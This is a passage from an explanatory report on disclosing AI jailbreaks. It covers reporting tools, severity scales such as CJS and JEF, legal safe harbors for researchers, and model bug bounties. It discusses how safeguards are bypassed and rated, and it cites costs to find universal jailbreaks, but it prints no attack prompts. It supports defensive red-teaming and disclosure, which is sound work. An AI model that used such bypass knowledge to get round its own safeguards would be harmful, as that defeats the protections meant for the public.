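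Delivery is much less complete than the list suggests. When the tool launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre called it a demo and said that reports reached only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* confirms a connection to CERT/CC, whose staff review incoming reports and may contact the affected companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but no developer appears to have announced since the launch that it accepts reports through the tool. A finder should still send the report through the developer's own channel and ask for an acknowledgement.

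It is also too early to say whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker fixes. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer wording and "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave comparing FLARE-AI with existing systems to future research.

### Handling dangerous evidence

A report on a weapons jailbreak should prove that the attack works without spreading the model's answer. The developer needs the prompt to reproduce the attack, but the finder can remove the hazardous details from the answer and describe in general terms what they covered. If the report includes a session identifier, the developer can retrieve the full answer from its own logs. If the developer's specialists need the original text to judge its accuracy, they can request it separately.

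Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, aims to give developers representative, reproducible examples. It may withhold details that would help someone produce dangerous weapons materials, and it may tell developers more than it tells the public. It may redact personal information, which matters in reports of data-extraction attacks. It sometimes withholds some of its attack prompts so it can later check whether a fix works on inputs the developer has not seen.

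Ordinary email is a poor way to send a working jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues specify TLS 1.3, a standard for encrypting data in transit, for FLARE-AI's communications, but TLS does not protect a file once it is in someone's inbox. The finder should ask the developer for a secure upload page or a public encryption key, and encrypt the file before sending it. A tool that sends one report to many recipients adds another risk, because some recipients run public databases. FLARE-AI is designed to send databases only the public information, but the finder should still check the recipient list and leave working prompts out of any copy that doesn't need them.

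Child sexual abuse material, whether real or AI-generated, requires a different procedure. Possessing it or submitting it as evidence may be a crime, even for someone who meant to report a flaw. A finder who encounters it should stop testing, because another attempt could produce more, and should never attach it to a flaw report or forward it to a developer or colleague. The finder should instead report it to the authorities or a designated hotline, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, and follow their instructions before saving or sending anything.

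Child-safety organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended keeping the evidence separate from the flaw report. The reporter gives the prompts and any images only to the authorities, under their guidance, but can tell the developer in a sanitised report which model is affected and that it poses a child-safety risk. Some of the experts would remove free-text fields from the sanitised report, because even a detailed description could amount to distributing illegal content.

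## Rating how severe a jailbreak is

A developer with several jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first, how long to ask each finder to stay silent, and whether anyone outside the company needs to know. All three decisions depend on severity. A minor bypass can wait for the next routine update, and leaking its details would do little damage. A jailbreak that gives strangers expert help attacking a power grid needs a response within hours, and its finder has more reason to keep the details secret.

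Anthropic promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It also says it will tell the relevant government officials about significant jailbreaks. CNAS wants governments to match their response to severity too. The mildest response is to patch the individual jailbreak, and the strongest is to cut off public access to the model. If a jailbreak makes cyberattacks easier for many people, a government can also help the likely targets strengthen their defences.

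Developers had no shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in June 2026, when a disputed jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

### What CVSS measures

Software companies already have a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability with how much the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation depends partly on whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to do something first.

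Under CVSS 3.1, a vulnerability that does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may therefore score 0, because the system that runs the model is unharmed. A data-extraction attack can score much higher because it breaches confidentiality. CVSS 3.1 also rates the complexity of an attack only as low or high, so it cannot record a success rate such as 28%.

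CVSS has problems even with software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a base score does not show whether attackers are using a vulnerability or whether the affected system is exposed to them. It cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams therefore also use other tools, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision process that considers more of this context.

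### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published in July 2026, covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

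| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can already do the same | Output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
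| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how much the attacker needs to know about language models. If a jailbreak produces ten supposed vulnerabilities and only a hacking expert could pick out the two real ones, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

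Reviewers start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. This level is a floor: reviewers can raise it but cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
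- The developer has no fix available in the near term.
- The jailbreak is materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

A difficult jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if its finder reports it privately than if they post it online. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a developer that set its deadlines by CJS level alone would respond more slowly to the most careful finders. A low score is also accurate only if nobody else finds the same technique during the embargo.

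### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

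Anthropic used the same reasoning to argue that the reported bypass of Fable 5 was minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Techzine also called the bypass minor in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but said it knew very little about the details.

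These tests are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report was nothing special. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something more dangerous for other requests. To rate a jailbreak properly, reviewers need to try it on harder tasks than the finder chose.

### A second version from the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

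The Forum also scores jailbreaks on four axes, each from 0 to 3, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain counts most because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating.

The Forum defines its top scores more concretely than Anthropic does. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model can do roughly what the same model could do without safeguards, which a developer can test directly. It scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

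Neither scale has much of a track record yet. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, presents CJS as the measure for jailbreaks reported through Anthropic's program on the bounty platform HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks.

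### CNAS's axes and Microsoft's emphasis on consequences

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic outlined CJS. Three of them closely match axes on the industry scales.

| What the axis covers | CJS | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Universality |
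| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| Length and autonomy of the interaction | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. An attacker who gets one forbidden answer still has to act on it, whereas a jailbroken agent can do much of the work itself. Depth can also increase quickly. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days.

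CNAS's axes apply to any kind of harm, but CNAS offers no formula for combining them. It proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, reproduce each jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other developers' models before judging its severity.

According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft says that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Resilient Cyber makes the same point about CJS. A score for the technique does not distinguish between a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers, though these are very different events. The developer can rate the technique, but only the deployer knows what its copy of the model can access.

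### One jailbreak under two schemes

0DIN, a bug-bounty program that Mozilla started for AI models, measures something else again. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10, which can be written as:

JEF = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. R is the share of test subjects to which an attacker can redirect the technique. F is fidelity, or how fully the model supplies the prohibited content.

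A hypothetical jailbreak works on models from four of five vendors and on eight of ten models overall. It also works on all three cyber subjects a tester tries, with an average fidelity of 90%. Its score is 10 × (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.27), or 8.9. But if everything it produces is also available from free scanners and from older models that answer without a jailbreak, its capability gain is zero, so it is only informational under CJS.

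A different jailbreak could reverse the ranking. Suppose it works on one model from one vendor and is useful only for finding a single unknown vulnerability in widely deployed software. With the same fidelity, its JEF score would be 3.4, because it affects few models and an attacker cannot use it for other tasks. Under CJS it would score 0 for breadth but high for capability gain, and reviewers could raise the final level because of the vulnerability it was used to find.

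The two schemes' ratings differ because JEF measures how thoroughly a technique defeats safeguards across the industry, while CJS measures how much an attacker gains from it. JEF is more useful for deciding which developers to tell, since CJS has no axis for the number of vendors affected. CJS is a better guide to how urgently those developers need to act.

### Developers grading themselves

A developer's own staff usually rate severity, whichever scale it uses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity, because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Grades also vary between companies, and a finding that one treats as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scoring system, as some do.

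Anthropic replies that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but that an approximate common language is better than none. It has also published its draft for criticism, so a finder can score a report independently and dispute the result. The rule against lowering a level also offers some protection.

That protection is weakest where it matters most, in the scoring itself. The developer chooses the scores that go into the total, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before any total is calculated. The developer also chooses which other models to compare with its own. To check a rating of CJS-0, an outsider therefore needs to know which models the developer tested and what those models produced.

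Outsiders can measure some of the other axes themselves. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which put the cost above $14,200. Outsiders can use these costs to compare discoverability across developers, but the figures apply only to the attacks FAR.AI used. Capability gain is harder for outsiders to measure, because someone has to judge whether the output would help an expert.

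Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that finders should be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened. In the longer term, they want a third party to do the grading.

Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to an established standards group, preferably the one developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System at OWASP, a software security non-profit. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The move would therefore reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

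### Private rubrics for biological and chemical harm

Finders who report jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons have less guidance for rating severity. CJS and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions to their programs for these jailbreaks against rubrics that participants cannot see. A finder whose report receives a low grade therefore has no basis for disputing it.

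A developer can reasonably keep private its list of the details that make an answer dangerous, because the list would show an attacker what to look for. It could still publish what each severity level means and how it handles appeals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail to let a biosecurity specialist decide whether a report qualifies as severe.

0DIN has shown that at least part of the scoring can be public. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules that score answers from 0 to 100 on subjects including chemical and biological threats. These scores measure how much prohibited content a model produces, but they do not establish whether it would help someone who already has a textbook. That question matters more for severity, and answering it usually takes a specialist.

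### A baseline that moves

As other models improve, the capability gain from any given jailbreak falls. A jailbreak rated high this year could be rated informational in two years, even if it gives an attacker the same help. If every developer's models improve together, ratings could stay low while attackers become able to do much more harm.

The comparison also makes each developer's ratings depend on its competitors' safeguards. In the Forum's example, as Tom's Hardware reports it, a jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic adds little if an attacker can buy the same service on the black market or get help from a model with fewer safeguards. By that logic, one capable but poorly protected model lowers the scores of similar jailbreaks in all other models. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model as proof that a jailbreak of their own adds nothing.

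Developers reply that the baseline should move because defenders' tools improve too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Anthropic argues that once many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it as well. The Forum adds that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline "an open question".

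The developers' argument is convincing for software vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell, which defenders can patch once they know about them. It is less convincing for ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders even when other models can write it. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all requests for ransomware for that reason, yet a jailbreak that obtained ordinary ransomware from Fable 5 could still have a capability gain of zero. The argument would be weaker still for biological weapons, because people can't be patched as software can.

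Reviewers could record the date of each rating and the tools they used for comparison, and rate the harm separately from how much the jailbreak adds to what those tools already offer. If the severity rating later fell, readers could tell whether the jailbreak had become less dangerous or the same harmful help had become easier to get elsewhere.

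## Legal protection for researchers who test in good faith

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means breaking its developer's rules. A ban on asking for weapons instructions, for example, applies even to a researcher who plans to report the answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) concluded that the leading developers' terms of service prohibited testing for most sensitive flaws. A developer can protect researchers with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban those who test in good faith within stated rules. Developers wrote most existing safe harbors for software vulnerabilities, and it is often unclear whether these promises cover testing for jailbreaks.

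### What a finder risks

| Risk | Who can act | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Developer | Monitoring flags the test prompts as misuse |
| Breach of usage terms | Developer | The terms forbid jailbreaks, reverse engineering or automated data collection |
| Computer-misuse law | Prosecutors; in the US, also the developer | The finder enters a system, or part of one, without permission |
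| Anti-circumvention law | Copyright holders and developers; sometimes prosecutors | The finder gets around a technical lock on copyrighted work |
| Possession of illegal output | Prosecutors | The model produces material that is a crime to make or keep |

Account suspension is the best-documented of these risks. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

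A suspension can also stop a researcher's other work on the same model. Longpre and colleagues report that some people therefore choose milder topics or share results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risk deterred entirely.

Developers enforce their rules on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. If one in 10,000 of those bans affected a good-faith researcher, that would be 145 researchers in six months.

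Legal threats are rarer, but they do occur. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in the New York Times's copyright suit, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. A finder who tests released weights on their own computer avoids much of this risk, because they have no account to lose and don't access anyone else's server. But the model's licence still applies. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

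### United States law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue over the same conduct. An ordinary jailbreak probably does not qualify. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A researcher who types a jailbreak into their own account is using access they already have, but their legal position is much weaker if they reach another customer's files. A researcher may have to pay a lawyer to establish the difference, and the threat of a lawsuit can deter testing even if the developer would probably lose.

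In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoid harming people, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it.

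The policy may also leave out much of the testing that matters for AI, because getting a model to explain how to make a weapon does not necessarily reveal a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to extend it.

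Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and security research already has one. For the 2024 round, a petitioner requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne supported an exemption for good-faith AI research, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the Copyright Office to extend the security research exemption to AI safety research.

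The Librarian refused the new exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register accepted that the research was important but found that most of the obstacles came from developers' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. This is somewhat reassuring for a finder who only types prompts, because it suggests that the problem lies mainly outside copyright law. But the Librarian did not rule that jailbreaks are lawful, and developers can still suspend accounts and bring contract claims.

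### The UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence and has no specific defence for good-faith research. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks permission from whoever is entitled to control it, so a developer's written permission is especially valuable in the UK. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. A defence limited to computer access would not protect researchers from charges over dangerous outputs they obtain from a model. Under UK terrorism law, it can be an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse.

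In November 2025 the government proposed a narrower change that would let designated bodies, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. It would not cover independent finders.

A 2013 directive requires EU countries to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to information systems, but they differ in how they treat researchers. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each country to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure, but only encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Since 2023 Belgium has protected researchers who report promptly and do no more than is necessary to prove a vulnerability, and Portugal created a similar exemption in December 2025. A researcher in Belgium who tests a server in another country can't assume that Belgian protection applies there.

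The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models directly. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, including the developer's disclosure procedure. The code is voluntary, and the promise comes with access the developer grants for evaluation, so someone testing from an ordinary account cannot safely rely on it.

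### What a safe-harbor clause can and cannot promise

Most clauses protect people based on what they do, so an amateur can qualify as easily as a professor. But there are exceptions, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which excludes anyone on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions.

The rules researchers must follow are usually similar to those for software testing. Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than is needed to prove a vulnerability exists, to leave other people's accounts alone and not to keep data they come across. They must not demand payment as a condition of disclosure. They must also wait for written notice from Anthropic before telling anyone else about the vulnerability, although Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Finally, they must comply with all applicable laws, which is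 an awkward condition because researchers most need a safe harbor when the legality of a test is uncertain.

A developer can authorise testing only on systems it controls. If a hospital builds a chatbot on Claude, Anthropic cannot authorise a stranger to test the hospital's application. The finder needs the hospital's permission too, or should try to reproduce the flaw through Anthropic's own interface.

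The simplest protection a developer can offer researchers is a promise not to sue. It can go further by declaring the research authorised, which weakens a charge of unauthorised access, and by waiving any terms of service that would forbid the research. GitHub also promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It will share a report's technical details with an affected third party only if that party first commits to not taking legal action, and it will not identify the researcher without written permission.

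A developer can't make these promises on behalf of prosecutors or other companies. Its statement that it authorised the test would be useful evidence in court, but it wouldn't make it lawful to possess illegal material. Anthropic also makes its promise subject to its own legal obligations, and a court order could require it to disclose a researcher's name.

### Three developers' clauses compared

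OpenAI goes furthest in protecting jailbreak research. In November 2025, its bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd extended safe harbor to "model issues research", even though OpenAI did not accept or pay for jailbreaks there. The rules also took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflicted. But they limited researchers to testing systems in scope, and they classed issues with the content of prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope". OpenAI probably meant to protect this research, since its promise about model research is specific, but a cautious researcher would ask for written confirmation.

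Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is harder for a jailbreak researcher to rely on. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and the policy excludes adversarial testing, so its promise of legal protection doesn't cover jailbreak research. Anthropic invites people to email jailbreak reports, but that invitation doesn't give them permission to test. Researchers can get permission through Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest protected model for authorised testing.

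IBM (2025) protects "Good Faith Security Research", which it defines as testing or investigating a security flaw or vulnerability without causing harm. The definition closely follows the Justice Department's and has the same difficulty with jailbreaks.

| Clause | What it protects | Does it cover jailbreak testing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bounty rules | Vulnerability research and model issues research | Apparently yes, without payment |
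| Anthropic, *Responsible Disclosure Policy* | Research on technical vulnerabilities | No, although Anthropic welcomes reports |
| Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* | Authorised testing by accepted participants | Yes, on the access provided |
| IBM, safe harbor policy | Good-faith security research | Only if the jailbreak counts as a security flaw |

The vendors that Piao and colleagues found to have no reporting channel also have no disclosure policy in which to offer a safe harbor.

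### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments, a legal and a technical safe harbor. Both would cover research into any behaviour a developer's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to take legal action against anyone who followed its disclosure rules in good faith. It would treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201 and waive conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

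The proposal's most important condition is that the developer should not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that decision for themselves at the time, and Anthropic still does in its 2025 policy. A researcher who publishes findings that embarrass a company then depends on that company's goodwill.

The technical safe harbor concerns accounts. A promise not to sue is of little use to someone who loses access halfway through a study. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect access, which a developer could combine:

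- **Review before testing.** Universities or non-profits would approve researchers and give them access through their own API keys. Each organisation would answer for misuse under its keys. Meta has shared social media data with researchers in a similar way, with the University of Michigan as intermediary.
- **Review after a suspension.** Researchers would register their names, accounts, topics and timetable in advance. If monitoring flagged an account, the developer would compare its activity with the registration. A researcher could appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the developer would restore the account if the research proved to be in good faith.

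Suppose a university team registers a study of jailbreaks in chemistry. The developer's monitoring flags the team's account for asking about nerve agents. A reviewer finds that the questions match the registered plan and that the team has reported its findings on time, so the account stays open. If the team had asked for help with a phishing campaign, registration would not have protected it.

Both routes favour people with institutional backing. Longpre and colleagues concede that a developer could choose only friendly partners, and their criteria for sparing a flagged account include affiliation with a recognised research institution. Many people who find jailbreaks have no such affiliation, so they would depend on the legal safe harbor and any appeals process the developer opened to everyone.

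### HackerOne's safe harbor and what developers have adopted

HackerOne (2026) turned much of the legal protection into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026. Companies that use its platform can adopt it alongside the safe harbor for conventional security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022. Companies that adopt the AI safe harbor agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work. The AI safe harbor applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

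HackerOne's guidance expressly covers tests of safety bypasses and unintended outputs. HackerOne says companies shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith, and that they should look to common best practice if they and the researcher disagree. This is clearer than any of the developers' clauses above, but HackerOne provides no tribunal to settle disagreements, and its promises concern legal claims and terms of service rather than a researcher's right to keep an account. Adopting the text also doesn't change which systems a company's program covers, so a finder has to read the program's scope as well as look for the badge.

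OpenAI made the clearest change of any developer. It read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and, before the proposal was published, extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere took a simpler approach. Its usage policy at the time allowed adversarial attacks on its API if the tester immediately reported any output that broke the rules and used it only to document the attack.

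More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Progress since then has been slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. When Anthropic (2026) closed its old disclosure program on HackerOne in May and moved to a public bounty, the old program's record listed HackerOne's standard safe harbor as in force but left the entry for the AI safe harbor blank. The blank entry doesn't mean Anthropic refused the AI safe harbor, and the new bounty has its own terms. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March but left jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. Overall, developers have been more willing to expand paid testing by people they select than to protect other researchers.

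### Whether a safe harbor would protect misusers

The main argument against a broad safe harbor is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it. A developer often sees only the prompts, and a researcher's request for a weapon recipe can look exactly like a criminal's. If developers had to tolerate such requests, attackers would get more time and more attempts.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, which the researcher would have to justify afterwards. The safe harbor would not cover someone who kept the findings secret, used them to cause harm or broke the law. Longpre and Appel would have developers refrain from legal action only when there was no evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. This reply is persuasive for lawsuits, because a usage policy is unlikely to deter a criminal and a developer loses very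 little by promising not to sue people who report flaws to it.

This argument is less persuasive for accounts. A developer can refuse legal protection to an impostor after the fact, but it cannot take back instructions that the model has already given. An exemption from monitoring would therefore be dangerous if anyone could get one by claiming to be a researcher. Vetting reduces this risk, and developers already do it for related purposes. Anthropic, for example, lets independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters apply for access with adjusted cyber safeguards, though its usage policy still applies. Developers could use the same kind of check to decide who may test the safeguards themselves.

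Letting researchers appeal a suspension is less risky than exempting them, because the developer can stop a suspicious account first and restore it once a reviewer has seen the evidence. A dated report to the developer, a record of limited testing and an explanation of the method would help distinguish a good-faith researcher from someone who collected dangerous answers and told nobody. Appeals would delay researchers and take up the developer's staff time, some of it spent on false appeals from people it had rightly banned.

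Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the counter-arguments in depth and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. Developers could supply some of the evidence by publishing how many suspended users claimed to be researchers, how many of those claims they accepted, and whether anyone whose account was restored later misused the model.

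## Bug bounties and the confidentiality terms attached to them

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay selected finders for biological jailbreaks, but the finders must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics object that the secrecy has no time limit and can stop a finder from warning other developers.

### How a model bounty runs

Finders first apply to join a bounty program. OpenAI (2026) asks for their name, affiliation and a summary of their experience. It has also invited people from its own list of trusted biology testers. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and sends invitations through HackerOne. Successful applicants sign the NDA, then get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model to attack. This copy has the same classifiers as the public version.

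Participants receive a list of harmful questions and look for a single technique that gets the model to answer them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that produced answers to all five questions, each asked in a new chat, without triggering moderation. A fixed list lets the developer test whether a technique is "universal" and compare entries. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal its list, presumably because the questions show which details it considers most dangerous.

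The developer then grades the answers. Anthropic uses a private rubric to score their detail and accuracy, and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI reserved its full GPT-5.5 prize for the first person to clear all five questions and could give smaller awards at its discretion, so anyone who finished later had no guarantee of payment.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcome bug bounties but warn that sorting the reports can be a significant burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advise developers to deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders.

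### The main programs and their results

| Program | Dates | Target | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first private bounty | Announced August 2024 | One jailbreak for ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 3–10 February 2025 | Eight questions, set as levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, second private bounty | 2025 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers | $25,000 |
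| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | One prompt for ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | One prompt for ten questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, standing biology program | Terms dated March 2026 | Universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 28 April–27 July 2026 | One prompt for five questions | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
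| OpenAI, standing biology program | From July 2026 | Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 or a later model | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | From July 2026 | Any potential cyber jailbreak | None |

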